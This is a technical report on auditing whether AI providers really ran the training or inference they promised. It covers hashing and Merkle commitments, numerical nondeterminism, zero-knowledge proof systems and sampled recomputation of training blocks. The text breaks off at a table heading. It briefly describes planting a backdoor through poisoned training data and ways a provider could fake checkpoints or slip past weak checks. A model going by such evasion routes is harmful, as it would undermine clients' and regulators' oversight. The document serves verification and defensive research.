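# Dense evidence and practical overhead in auditing AI training and inference

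## What an audit checks and what its evidence costs

Auditing AI computation means checking that a company that trains or runs an AI model for a client did the work it agreed to do. The client uploads training data or sends a prompt, and gets back a model or an answer. Audits are needed because the computation happens in the company's data center, where the client can't see it. With proprietary models such as GPT or Gemini, the client also can't inspect the weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model.

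The provider is the company that trains or runs the model, and the auditor is the party that checks its work, which may be the client, a regulator or a foreign government under a treaty. The auditor checks the work against a specification, which is what the provider promised to run. For a model in service, *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) defines the specification as covering the architecture and weights, the numerical precision, the settings for picking words and the random seed (a starting number that makes random choices repeatable). For training, the specification must also cover the data and the learning schedule.

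### Ways to deviate

The most obvious reason for a provider to cheat is to save money. It can serve a smaller model than the one it advertises, or the same model more heavily quantized, with each weight stored in fewer bits. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists both, along with training services that skip part of the client's data or omit declared steps. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a client who pays for three passes over 100,000 examples and receives a model trained with one pass over 50,000. That is a sixth of the work, and the model may still be good enough to pass a rough check.

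Other deviations aren't meant to save money. A malicious employee could plant a backdoor by adding poisoned examples to the training data, so that a certain phrase triggers hidden behavior, and then delete the examples. A provider could also alter the model's answers before sending them, to steer the client's decisions.

Then there are bugs. Both of the following cases involve them, and neither involves proven fraud.

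Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, publishes the weights of its Kimi K2 models, so any vendor can serve them. Its *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends each vendor 4,000 requests and records when the model calls an outside tool, such as a search program. The score measures agreement with Moonshot's own service. Repeat runs of that service averaged 84% for the K2 0905 version, so Moonshot accepts anything above 80%. In the results of November 15, 2025, most vendors passed, but Groq scored 69.5% and Nebius 50.6%, with about half as many tool calls as the official service. Several vendors that passed did badly on a second measure, the share of tool calls in the required format. Moonshot's own service scored 100%, while Together, Baseten and two others scored around 72%.

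Such scores can come from serving errors as well as from cheaper substitute models. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an example. vLLM is an open-source program for serving models, and an engineer who loaded the official Kimi K2 weights into it got 218 successful tool calls where more than 1,200 should have appeared. The main fault was a formatting option that vLLM silently dropped. Without it, the prompt lacked the marker that opens the model's turn, so the model continued the user's text instead of replying. After the engineer and the Kimi team fixed this and two smaller mismatches, the count rose to about 1,000. A vendor with exactly the right weights could therefore have looked, from outside, like one of the worst cheats on the list. Moonshot later reported in *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* that wrong sampling settings caused a significant portion of the odd benchmark results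 it had looked into.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes the second case, in which three separate bugs within the company degraded the answers of its Claude models in August and September 2025. From August 5, a routing error sent 0.8% of requests for one model, Sonnet 4, to servers configured for much longer prompts. A routine change on August 29 increased that share, which peaked at 16%. A misconfiguration on August 25 made improbable words likely, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers. At about the same time, a change to the code that picks words exposed a compiler fault that could exclude the most probable word.

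Users had complained since early August, but Anthropic began investigating only late in the month and fixed the routing on September 4. Its evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading many of the bad conversations, and the complaints differed so much between platforms that they looked like noise. Anthropic took weeks even though it had full access to its own machines and a strong incentive to find the fault. A client who saw only the answers would presumably have done worse.

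Rerunning the computation on a sound system should expose bugs of this kind, but not everything that makes a service worse. In March and April 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, got worse for many users. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces this to three changes in the product around the model: a lower default for how long the model reasons, a bug that kept deleting its earlier reasoning, and an added instruction to be brief. The layer that runs the model was unaffected. An auditor who reran the model on the same inputs would have found nothing wrong, unless the specification had also fixed the default settings and the standing instructions.

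### What there is to record

Training repeats one step many thousands of times. In the forward pass, the provider runs a batch of examples through the model's layers from first to last. Each layer turns the numbers it receives, called activations, into new ones, and the last layer produces a prediction. The provider measures the prediction's error as a single number, the loss. The backward pass then goes from the last layer to the first and computes a gradient for each weight, which is how the loss would change if that weight moved a little. Finally, an optimizer moves each weight a small distance in the direction that reduces the loss.

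Most optimizers use more than the latest gradient. AdamW, a common one, keeps two running averages for every weight, so this optimizer state takes up twice as much room as the model. In symbols, with θ for the weights, s for the optimizer state, ∇θ for the gradients and η for settings such as the learning rate, step t ends with

(θₜ₊₁, sₜ₊₁) = Update(θₜ, sₜ, ∇θₜ, η).

A checkpoint, a saved copy from which training can restart, must therefore include both θ and s. With the same weights but different averages, the next training step would be different.

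Apart from rounding, the starting state, the batch and the settings determine every number in a training step. An auditor can therefore check a step by recomputing it, and the provider does not need to record every number. Jin and colleagues divide a training run into blocks, each covering a few neighboring layers over a few steps, and record only the boundary states, the values that pass from one block to the next. An auditor can regenerate everything inside a block from its boundary states.

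Inference, or running a finished model, needs only the forward pass and has two phases. The model first processes the whole prompt at once. It then generates the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, with a new pass for each token because each depends on the ones before it. Each pass yields a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a sampling routine uses these scores and the random seed to pick one. The auditor already has the answer, so it can feed in the prompt and answer together and get the scores for all positions in one parallel pass. According to Karvonen and colleagues, throughput in this mode is often three to five times that of generation.

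### Hashes, commitments and Merkle trees

A record is of little use if the provider can rewrite it after the audit begins. Hash functions, which turn data of any size into a short string (32 bytes for the widely used SHA-256), prevent this. The US standards agency NIST calls a hash function secure when nobody can feasibly find data that fits a given hash, or two different pieces of data with the same hash. Changing even one digit in a file will almost certainly change its hash.

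This gives a simple form of commitment. The provider sends the auditor the hash of a record today and keeps the record. When it reveals the record later, the auditor hashes it and compares. (If the record is short enough to guess, the provider mixes in a random number first, so that the auditor cannot find it by trial and error.)

A Merkle tree does the same for many records at once. Say the provider has saved four checkpoints, A, B, C and D. It hashes each one to get a, b, c and d, and then hashes them together in pairs:

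- ab = hash(a, b) and cd = hash(c, d)
- root = hash(ab, cd)

The provider sends only the root. If the auditor later asks for C, the provider opens the commitment at that point by sending C and two hashes, d and ab. The auditor hashes C to get c, combines c with d to get cd, combines ab with cd, and checks that the result equals the root it received earlier. A, B and D stay private. Opening one record takes two hashes in a tree of four records and one more each time the number of records doubles, so a tree over a million records needs about 20.

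Now suppose the provider never did the training between B and C. It adds a little random noise to B, labels the result C, and builds the tree as before. Every opening still succeeds. The auditor learns that C is the file the provider committed to, but not how C was produced. To find out, the auditor has to load B, run the promised steps on the promised data, and see whether the result is C. Jin and colleagues treat the integrity of the stored data and the correctness of the computation as separate properties, and their audits check both.

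B could also be fake, so the chain has to start from something the provider could not have made up for the audit. In this scheme, the provider publishes the hash of its base model before it signs any contract, and the client hashes its own training data.

The commitment still adds something to recomputation, because the provider must fix all four checkpoints before it learns which stretch the auditor will rerun. Without this requirement, the provider could wait for the auditor's choice and do the missing work for that stretch only.

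### Why an honest rerun can differ

Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so (a + b) + c need not equal a + (b + c). Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains the effect using numbers with three significant digits. In that format, if a = 1230, b = 4 and c = 4, adding from left to right gives 1230, because each time a 4 is added, the sum of 1234 rounds back to 1230. Adding the two 4s first gives 1230 + 8 = 1238, which rounds to 1240.

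Every layer of a model adds up long lists of numbers, and the order of the additions can depend on conditions that aren't in any specification. A server handles many customers' requests in one batch, and its software may split up the sums differently for large and small batches. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different numbers at busy and quiet times. Thinking Machines, an AI company, says this varying load is the main reason nearly all language model services give inconsistent results even with the randomness switched off.

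Small numerical differences between a run and its rerun complicate an audit, because a difference in even the last digit produces an entirely different hash. Comparing hashes therefore tests the computation only if the rerun is bit-exact, meaning identical in every bit. Otherwise, the auditor needs the recorded numbers themselves and a tolerance, which is the largest difference it will accept. How large the tolerance must be, and whether providers could remove the differences altogether, is disputed. For now, the provider has to keep the numbers as well as their hashes.

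### Four costs and a trade-off

The provider's overhead includes slowdown and storage. Provider slowdown is the extra time a job takes because the provider is also producing evidence. When Jin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, on 2,048 examples, the job took 62.8 seconds without records and 76.1 seconds with them, an increase of 21%. Most of such a delay typically comes from computing hashes, because training has to stop for it. The provider also has to store the records in case of an audit, and this short job produced 146 gigabytes of them.

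The third overhead is the data that must be sent to the auditor. Hashes are so small that sending them hardly matters. Some methods instead send fingerprints, which are compact summaries of the model's internal values. Karvonen and colleagues give a typical fingerprint size of 5 to 20 bytes per token.

The fourth is verification overhead, the time and hardware that checking takes. Jin and colleagues check blocks inside a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated area of a processor, and checking one block of four layers and eight steps took 48 seconds. The training job above took 76 seconds and contains at least 128 such blocks, so checking them all one after another would take more than an hour and a half. Testing behavior from outside also takes time and hardware. Moonshot AI needed about 15 hours on two eight-GPU servers to run its full set of benchmarks.

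Jin and colleagues write that integrity "demands dense evidence and thorough checking", whereas practicality requires low overhead while the job runs and affordable verification afterwards. Density and thoroughness are separate choices. Density is how much the provider records. Denser recording, with blocks of two layers and four steps, cuts the time to check a single block from 48 seconds to 21, but raises the slowdown from 21% to 36% and storage from 146 gigabytes to 201. The provider bears this overhead on every job, including those nobody audits. Thoroughness is the sampling rate, the share of blocks that the auditor recomputes. Lowering it saves the auditor money but reduces the detection probability, the chance that the audit finds at least one deviation.

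An audit can also put nearly all the work on the provider by using a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a computation was correct without revealing its secret inputs. Checking the proof takes the auditor seconds at most, but Xia and colleagues report that proving a single forward pass of a 13-billion-weight model takes close to 15 minutes.

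## The case for proving every computation

An auditor who recomputes only a sample of the work may miss a provider that deviates rarely. Cryptographic proofs close this gap by covering every reply. The provider commits to its weights once, then sends with each reply a proof that y = F(W, x, r), where y is the reply, F the model's computation, W the committed weights, x the prompt and r the random seed. The proof covers every operation in F, so a provider that skips a layer to save money must compute that layer anyway to complete the proof, and saves nothing. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, puts the chance of forging a proof in the system of that name at about 1 in 10³¹ per attempt.

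A proof lets a client check a computation without the access or trust that other methods require. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reviews those methods from the position of someone who uses a closed model. Rerunning the model or comparing fingerprints requires the weights, the full prompt with any hidden instructions, and the seed, and such a client never has all of these. Trusted hardware works without them, but the client has to rely on the chip maker's keys and firmware. If several companies run the same model and compare results, at least one of them has to be honest. In the newest proof systems, security depends mainly on hash functions, and anyone can check the proof file on an ordinary processor, even years later, while the weights stay secret.

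Few other methods would work as well as proving every computation when the parties distrust each other. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests uses ranging from consumer products to checking whether a lab complies with rules on the pace of AI development.

### Turning the model into equations

Proof systems work in a finite field. For a prime p, this is the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, and every calculation keeps only the remainder after division by p. With p = 101, 10 × 20 gives 99, because 200 = 101 + 99. Results never need rounding, including the results of division. Dividing by 2, for example, is the same as multiplying by 51, because 2 × 51 = 102, which leaves a remainder of 1.

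Models normally run on floating-point numbers, which need rounding, so the provider must first define an integer version of the model. In Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, every weight is a whole number between −127 and 127, and fixed rules determine how to scale and round each result. Sable's prime is 2,130,706,433.

The prime has to be larger than any number the model can produce. Modulo 101, for example, 45 and 146 are the same number, so a provider could pass off one as the other. A sum of 32,768 products of Sable's small integers can reach about 529 million, safely below p, and Solberg proves a bound of this kind for every step. Earlier systems such as zkLLM, from 2024, avoid the problem by using primes of about 256 bits, but a GPU then needs several operations for each multiplication.

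The provider runs the integer model and collects all the intermediate values, which cryptographers call the witness. It then has to convince the auditor, without sending the witness, that these values satisfy the model's equations.

### A sumcheck with four terms

Most of a model's arithmetic is matrix multiplication, and each entry of a matrix product is a sum of products. Take four activations, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and four weights, 2, 5, 3 and 6. The provider claims that

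1·2 + 2·5 + 3·3 + 4·6 = 45.

An auditor could add this up by hand, but real sums have thousands of terms and the weights may be secret. The sumcheck protocol lets the auditor verify the total while doing very little of the addition.

Two bits, x and y, label the four positions 00, 01, 10 and 11. The formula A(x, y) = 1 + 2x + y gives the activations, and B(x, y) = 2 + x + 3y gives the weights. Both formulas also have values at points that aren't positions, such as x = 2, and the auditor tests the provider at those points.

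1. The provider adds up the products A·B over y = 0 and y = 1 and sends the result as a polynomial in x, which is s(x) = 12 + 17x + 4x². The auditor checks that s(0) + s(1) = 12 + 33 = 45.
2. The auditor picks a random x, say 2, and computes s(2) = 62. The claim is now that, at x = 2, the products for y = 0 and y = 1 add up to 62.
3. The provider sends the polynomial for x = 2, which is t(y) = 20 + 19y + 3y². The auditor checks that t(0) + t(1) = 20 + 42 = 62.
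4. The auditor picks a random y, say 3, and computes t(3) = 104. This has to equal A(2, 3) × B(2, 3), and it does: 8 × 13 = 104.

Suppose the provider had claimed 50. It would have to start with a false polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 sum to 50, such as 12 + 22x + 4x². Two different polynomials of degree 2 agree at no more than two points (these two agree only at x = 0), so a random x almost certainly falls where they differ. At x = 2 the false polynomial gives 72 instead of 62, and the provider has to defend this new false claim in the next round. It can keep lying until step 4, which uses the values 8 and 13, because it can't choose those values. In a field with p elements, the chance that x falls where the two polynomials agree is at most 2/p in each round. Sable draws its random numbers from an enlarged field with about 2¹²⁴ elements.

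The number of rounds grows slowly, from two for four terms to thirty for a billion. The provider's work is heavier because each round requires a pass over all the remaining terms, though their number halves each time. A single sumcheck can also cover a whole matrix product if the auditor asks about a random combination of its entries instead of each entry separately.

The 13 in step 4 is a claim about the weights, which the provider proves by opening its commitment to them. The 8 is a claim about the activations, which are the previous layer's output, so the provider proves it with another sumcheck over that layer. The proof continues backward through the layers, from the reply to the prompt.

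This exchange doesn't require a live verifier. The provider hashes everything it has sent so far and uses the hash as the next random number. It can't predict the hash before fixing its message, so it can't prepare a lie to match. The result is a file anyone can check.

### Tables for the rest, and a commitment to the weights

Some steps, such as rounding and the exponential in the attention mechanism, don't reduce to sums of products. For these, both sides agree in advance on a table of every valid input with its output, and the provider proves that each input-output pair it used is in the table.

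Sable does this with a method called LogUp, which turns the question into a sum of fractions. Say the table holds the entries 1, 2 and 3, and the computation used 2, 2 and 3. Then for any number Z

1/(Z − 2) + 1/(Z − 2) + 1/(Z − 3) = 2/(Z − 2) + 1/(Z − 3).

The left side has one fraction for each lookup. On the right, the numerators count how often the provider used each table entry. If the provider had slipped in a 7, the left side would contain 1/(Z − 7), and no choice of counts could cancel it, so a test at one random Z exposes the lie. (In a real table each entry is a pair, and the protocol folds input and output into one number with a random multiplier.)

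In a finite field, the check misses a false entry if the provider uses it exactly p times, because the fractions then add up to p/(Z − 7), which is zero modulo p. Sable's proof for one sequence of 16,384 tokens makes about 720 billion lookups, and p is only about two billion, so Solberg splits the lookups into 726 groups, each smaller than p.

The commitment to the weights also needs more than a plain Merkle tree. A Merkle tree lets the provider open only the items it has stored, and the sumcheck above needs the value at the point (2, 3), which isn't one of them. So the provider first encodes the weights with an error-correcting code. Sable turns each block of about 8 million weights into 16 million coded values and hashes those. Any two different blocks of weights then disagree in more than half of their coded values, and a further protocol ties the value at (2, 3) to the coded values. If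 the provider answers for different weights, a modest number of random openings (153 per block in Sable) will reveal it.

A proof doesn't automatically keep a model's weights secret. Each opening reveals a few coded values, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 of Sable's proofs would reveal every weight. The system therefore suits only models whose weights are already public. A zero-knowledge system has to use random numbers to mask the values it opens.

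### Why proving costs so much more than running

A server running a model discards most intermediate values within moments, but a prover has to commit to them. For a sequence of 4,096 tokens, Sable commits to 117 billion numbers. Of these, 34 billion are weights, and the rest come to about 20 million per token. At 16,384 tokens the total is 638 billion, or about 2.5 terabytes at four bytes each. No single machine in Solberg's tests could hold that in memory, so the prover handles one layer at a time and recomputes values it would otherwise have stored.

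The arithmetic is slower too. AI chips are fast because they have special circuits for multiplying matrices of 8-bit and 16-bit numbers. Most provers don't use these circuits, because field arithmetic runs on a GPU's ordinary integer units. Encoding and hashing add more time. Xia and colleagues cite a case in which committing to 268 million numbers and proving one claim about them took 463 seconds on a fast server processor, and a language model's witness is hundreds of times larger. Yang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *OpenLLM*, attribute the overhead to the many non-linear operations and the need to represent real numbers in a finite field, which can also reduce precision.

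Xia and colleagues timed several provers and found no single cause of slowness. In zkLLM, opening the commitments took the largest share of the time at 1,024 tokens, but at 2,048 tokens computing the witness did, with 44%. Moving data took at most 8% of the time wherever they measured it. Memory mattered more, because it determines whether a proof can run at all. Proving one step of fine-tuning a 13-billion-weight model on 2,048 tokens ran out of memory on a 40-gigabyte card but took 327 seconds on an 80-gigabyte card. They also applied four plausible improvements to zkLLM, one after another. Some reduced the time and others increased it, and the total went from 29.1 seconds to 29.0.

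### What FlashProve proves

FlashProve is the most prominent attempt so far to prove the output of a large model. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team released it in November 2026 with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, and tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion weights. Maverick is a mixture of experts, meaning that each token passes through only a few of the many blocks in a layer, so the prover does work only for the about 16 billion weights that process each token.

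*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the one-time commitment to the weights took 39 minutes in tests. A single H100 GPU with 24 processor cores and about 290 gigabytes of main memory then proved about 110 tokens a second. The proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 megabytes, and checking it takes 17 seconds on 24 processor threads or 21 seconds on one. Proving took about 72 times as much GPU time overall as serving the same model with vLLM on eight H100s, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load, when vLLM presumably used its hardware most efficiently.

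These are good figures for a model of this size, but the rate of 110 tokens a second depends on batching. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports 111 tokens a second for 24 requests at once but only 17 for a single request, which takes about a minute.

More importantly, that figure includes every token in a request, even those in the prompt. According to Solberg, a FlashProve proof under the default settings checks one output token. It shows that this token is the model's most probable continuation of the 1,024 tokens before it, but doesn't show where those tokens came from. A batch of 24 proofs occupies the GPU for about 223 seconds, so FlashProve checks one output token roughly every nine seconds. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard than "most probable".

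Solberg lists further limits. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, which chat services commonly use to vary their answers. If the provider cuts a reply short, the proof still passes because it is valid for the shorter reply. The longest context in the tests was 1,024 tokens, whereas Sable has proved 16,384. The masking that hides the weights can be used only a limited number of times, so one commitment lasts for at most 688,127 batches. At 24 requests per batch, that is about 16.5 million requests, enough to keep a single GPU busy for nearly five years.

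FlashProve starts from weights stored in 4 bits each and replaces the model with an integer function. On two sets of text, this function's top-ranked token differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions. One different token can change everything after it, so a provider that serves the 16-bit model will soon produce a reply that it can't prove.

To check the proof system itself, the team stated the protocol in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, and proved there that honest proofs pass, that false ones fail except with tiny probability, and that proofs don't reveal the weights. Pogorelec cautions that the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code agree, although the verifier written in Lean and the faster one in C++ gave the same answer on every test proof. The prover has no such formal backing. This matters less for catching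 false results, since a sound verifier rejects whatever a faulty prover gets wrong, but a faulty prover could still leak the weights.

Sable has almost the opposite strengths. Its proof covers every generated token, the random sampling and the stopping rule, but it doesn't hide the weights, and it takes up 135 mebibytes for a request of 4,096 tokens. Neither system yet covers a complete reply while keeping the weights secret, and the case for full proof depends on doing both.

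### Setting the figures side by side

*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that combination, but with much smaller models. It uses zero-knowledge proofs to show that a finished reply is correct, covering all the tokens at once rather than token by token, which avoids repeating work as the context grows. The system proves 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 (124 million weights) and 86 for Gemma 3 (270 million), and checking takes 1 to 3.7 seconds. Spread over several machines, it reaches 1,855 tokens a minute. When Xia and colleagues tried DeepProve on a model with 7 billion weights, however, it failed in every configuration.

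Training is harder to prove than inference. VeriLoRA proves single steps of low-rank fine-tuning, in which the provider leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. When Xia and colleagues ran it on a model with 7 billion weights, a step on 64 tokens took 38 seconds, about 5,000 times as long as the same step without a proof. A step on 2,048 tokens took 253 seconds, or 11,100 times as long. Full proofs of frontier training, which changes all the weights over many thousands of steps, are impractical for now.

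| System | What it proved | Hardware | Time or rate | Multiple of ordinary running time | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 24 requests of 1,024 tokens | one H100 | about 223 s | 72 to 94 | Pogorelec, Razzaq |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 4,096 tokens | one RTX PRO 6000 | 92.5 s | 50 | Solberg |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3, 270 million weights | CPU server | 86 tokens a minute | 24 to about 1,000 | Gailly and colleagues, Xia and colleagues |
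| zkLLM | one layer of a 7-billion-weight LLaMA-2, 1,024 or 2,048 tokens | one A100 | 33.6 or 47.8 s | 341 or 249 | Xia and colleagues |
| VeriLoRA | one fine-tuning step, 7 billion weights, 2,048 tokens | one A100 | 253 s | 11,100 | Xia and colleagues |

The multiples in this table have different denominators, so they shouldn't be used to rank the systems. Sable's multiple of 50 is relative to Solberg's own program for serving the integer model. Relative to SGLang, a widely used serving program, it is about 90. For another model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, Sable's multiple is 17, mainly because Solberg's server generates text slowly with that model. Counting only the time to read the prompt, it is 41. FlashProve's multiples are also relative to reading prompts, according to Song, and a server usually takes longer per token to generate text.

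The systems also differ in the size of their primes, their security levels and whether they hide the weights. Even the same system can give different times when different people run it. Xia and colleagues ran zkLLM on one layer, and extrapolating to all 32 gives about 25 minutes, nearly twice as long as zkLLM's developers reported for a model almost twice the size. In a reworked version of zkLLM's code that Xia and colleagues used to test improvements, the proof wasn't tied to the values of the weights, so they could change the weights and the proof still passed. A fast time for such a proof would be of little use to a client who fears that the model has been substituted.

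Still, the evidence is clear enough to show the overhead's order of magnitude. The best proof systems for large models now take roughly 40 to 100 times as long as ordinary inference, and proving a fine-tuning step takes thousands of times as long as running it.

### Objections

The obvious objection is the cost. Proving takes 72 times as much GPU time as serving, so a company that serves a model on 100 GPUs would need another 7,200 to prove every request. Solberg prices a proof of 4,096 tokens at 6.4 cents, or about $16 per million tokens. The proofs also have to be stored and checked. At a million requests a day, FlashProve would produce almost 19 terabytes of proofs daily, and an auditor would need about 240 processor cores to keep up with checking them.

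One reply is that proving time is falling fast. Solberg calculates that zkLLM needed 30 picoseconds of proving time per weight per token in 2024, while FlashProve needs 0.56 (counting only the weights in use) and Sable needs 0.48 to 0.75 on Qwen2.5-32B. Part of this roughly fiftyfold improvement comes from newer GPUs, but smaller primes and better protocols helped too. Proving will probably get faster still. Of twenty hardware accelerators for proofs that Xia and colleagues reviewed, only three had been tested on a neural network, and none exploited the fact that a model's weights stay the same between requests. Another fiftyfold improvement would make a proof take about as much computing time as the inference itself. Present evidence doesn't justify relying on that, though, given how little the four improvements to zkLLM achieved.

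 The improvement would have to come from new protocols or new hardware.

The other answer is that the client doesn't have to wait for the proof. A provider can send the reply at once, keep the prompt, the reply and the seed, and make the proof overnight, when its GPUs are less busy. It doesn't need to store the intermediate values, because the integer model will reproduce them exactly. FlashProve already works on batches after the fact. However, delay doesn't reduce the proving work much beyond what batching saves. To reduce it further, the provider would have to prove only some requests. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* treats zero-knowledge proofs this way, as a "tentative plan B" for use on random samples of records that the provider has committed to earlier. But the remaining requests would then go unproven, which is the gap that full proof was meant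 to close.

Song's more basic complaint is that companies don't serve the integer model. Where its outputs differ from those of the served model, an honest provider can't produce a proof, and each failure also reveals a little about the hidden computation. The provider could avoid this by serving the integer model to everyone. Solberg's experience suggests that this is bearable but has drawbacks. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same top token as the original at 86.3% of positions, and it took 1.86 seconds for a job that SGLang did in about 1.1. The integer versions of the two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics.

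Song prefers to leave the served model unchanged and prove randomly chosen pieces of its floating-point computation, within set error limits. This gives a much weaker guarantee. Under the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation in every reply and still pass.

As Xia and colleagues point out, a valid proof of inference does not necessarily show that a large model produced the output. The remedy is to test the committed model as well as prove that it was used. A proof tied to the same commitment would also let outside evaluators confirm that customers get the model they evaluated, which they currently cannot do.

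## The case for committing to all of training and recomputing a sample

Proving a training step takes thousands of times as long as running it, while an auditor with similar hardware can repeat the step in about the time it originally took. Hashing also takes little compute, so the provider can train at close to full speed, hash its intermediate values as it goes, and send the client only the hashes. Later, the auditor picks a few stretches of the run and recomputes them. The rest of the record only takes up disk space.

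The client already has the hashes when the auditor chooses which steps to rerun, so a provider that skips work at some step has to hope that nobody reruns that step.

### Proof-of-Learning

Developers already save checkpoints in case a machine fails. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed also using them as evidence, both to settle who trained a model that someone may have stolen and to check the work of untrusted machines that share a training job.

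The provider saves the weights W every k steps, along with the settings, a list of the examples in each batch and a hash of those examples. To check an interval, the auditor loads the saved weights Wₜ, reruns the k steps and gets its own version, W′ₜ₊ₖ. It accepts the interval if

d(W′ₜ₊ₖ, Wₜ₊ₖ) ≤ δ,

where d is a measure of distance and δ the tolerance. In each epoch (one pass over the data) the auditor checks only the Q intervals in which the weights moved furthest. Genuine training tends to move in small steps, so Jia and colleagues expected a faked stretch to show up as a jump.

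If a developer trains for E epochs of S steps each and saves the weights every k steps, the saved weights take up (E·S/k)·|W|, where |W| is the size of one copy. In a test on ResNet-20, a small image classifier, E was 200 and S was 390, so saving once per epoch (k = 390), as many developers do, means storing 200 copies. An auditor who recomputes Q of the intervals between saves in each epoch runs about E·Q·k steps, which is a tenth of the training when k = 39 and Q = 1.

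The same test shows why the auditor can't just train from the beginning and compare the final models. A complete rerun with the same starting weights, data order and settings ended up about 95% as far from the original as an independently trained model would be, because tiny numerical differences grew over 78,000 steps. When the auditor restarted from a saved state at every step, the error was about a thousandth of that distance.

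Later analyses, including one by the original team, found that evidence of this kind did not establish honest training.

### Recording a run as a grid

An auditor using Proof-of-Learning needs the whole model to check even one step, so the client of a proprietary service, who isn't allowed to see the weights, can't do the check. The provider could run it for the client inside a TEE, but a large model and its optimizer state won't fit in the TEE's memory. Jin and colleagues' system, AFTUNE, avoids this problem by dividing the run by layer as well as by step.

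AFTUNE divides a training run into a grid of blocks, with the model's layers from bottom to top and the training steps from left to right. Each block covers B_L of the L layers and B_S of the T steps. For example, Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, and 2,048 examples in batches of 16 make 128 steps. With B_L = 4 and B_S = 8, the grid is 8 blocks high and 16 wide.

The provider records the data at each block's edges. At every step, activations enter through the bottom edge and leave through the top, and gradients travel the other way. The left edge holds the weights and optimizer state of the block's layers before its first step, and the right edge holds them after its last. Neighboring blocks share an edge, so the provider stores and hashes it once. For Llama, this reduces the sets of activations and gradients per step from sixteen to nine.

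Hashing so much data in one long sequence would hold up training, because most of the GPU would sit idle. AFTUNE cuts each array of numbers X into m chunks of a few thousand numbers and gives every chunk to its own GPU thread. The main processor then joins the chunk hashes end to end and hashes the result:

H(X) = H(h₀ ‖ h₁ ‖ … ‖ hₘ₋₁).

A matrix of 60 million numbers splits into about 20,000 chunks, which the GPU can hash in parallel. Changing one number or swapping two chunks changes H(X).

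When the client picks a block, the provider's TEE recomputes it:

1. It loads the block's starting weights and optimizer state and checks them against the committed hashes.
2. For each step, it loads the activations that entered the block, checks their hash, runs the layers forward and compares the output with the recorded output.
3. It does the same with the gradients that entered from above, running the layers backward.
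4. It updates the weights and compares them with the recorded ones.

The hashes have to match exactly, while the recomputed numbers only have to agree within a tolerance. The client learns whether the block passed and never sees the weights.

### Why checks of single blocks add up

The provider computed all these hashes itself, so it could have hashed invented numbers. A single check shows only that a block's recorded outputs follow from its recorded inputs, and those inputs may be wrong.

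Those inputs, however, are the outputs of other blocks. The activations come from the block below, the gradients from the block above and the weights from the block to the left. These links eventually lead back to values that the provider couldn't adjust for this client: the base model, whose hash it published before signing the contract, and the client's own examples and labels. A block and the one above it depend on each other, but the links don't form a circle, because at each step the forward pass finishes before the backward pass begins. The provider has to commit to all the blocks covering the same steps together, so that it can't fit one to another afterwards.

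If every block passes, the final model follows from the base model and the client's data, apart from numerical error. So if the final model isn't what the agreed training would have produced, at least one block must have outputs that don't follow from its inputs. The provider can choose where in the grid a false block appears, but it can't avoid having one unless it keeps every change within the tolerance. The chance that a sample finds a false block depends on how many blocks the deviation affects.

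A false block that isn't sampled does lasting damage to the model, but it doesn't hide further cheating. This is because its outputs are committed like all the others, and the blocks after it have to follow from them.

### What the record takes up

The provider hashes the weights at every boundary between blocks of steps, but because the weights are large, it saves a full checkpoint only at every I_C-th boundary. If the client picks a block that starts between checkpoints, the provider loads the last checkpoint before it and retrains up to the block's start. The TEE then checks the result against the committed hash. The check works only if the retraining is bit-exact, which requires deterministic operations and the same hardware and software. Some layers have no deterministic version, so the provider puts them in blocks of their own and saves their weights at every boundary.

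The total storage is

(⌈T/B_S⌉ / I_C) · (|θ| + |s|) + (⌈L/B_L⌉ + 1) · T · (|x| + |∇x|),

where the brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. The first part is the number of saved checkpoints times the size of one, made up of the weights θ and the optimizer state s. The second part is for the activations x and gradients ∇x. They cross one more edge than there are layer groups, and they do so at each of the T steps.

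In measurements of Qwen3-14B, an open 14-billion-weight model, with I_C = 8, going from blocks of 8 steps to blocks of 16 cuts the number of saved checkpoints from two to one. Storage falls from 206 gigabytes to 179, a difference of about one copy of the model. About 150 of the remaining 179 gigabytes are activations and gradients, which saving fewer checkpoints doesn't reduce. Thicker blocks save less storage than the formula suggests, presumably because the last edge, where the model scores every token in its vocabulary, is much larger than the others.

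These figures are for 2,048 examples. Storage grows in proportion to the length of the job, so three passes over 100,000 examples would require about 26 terabytes, at the lowest figure for Qwen3-14B. The provider has to keep that data for as long as the client may ask for an audit.

### What recording and checking cost

Jin and colleagues trained two language models on conversations about mental health and two vision models on photographs. Each job used 2,048 examples. They timed each job without records, then with records at three block sizes. The checks ran on an Intel processor whose TEE had 16 gigabytes of memory.

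| Model (training time without records) | Layers × steps per block | Training time | Overhead | Storage | Time to check one block |
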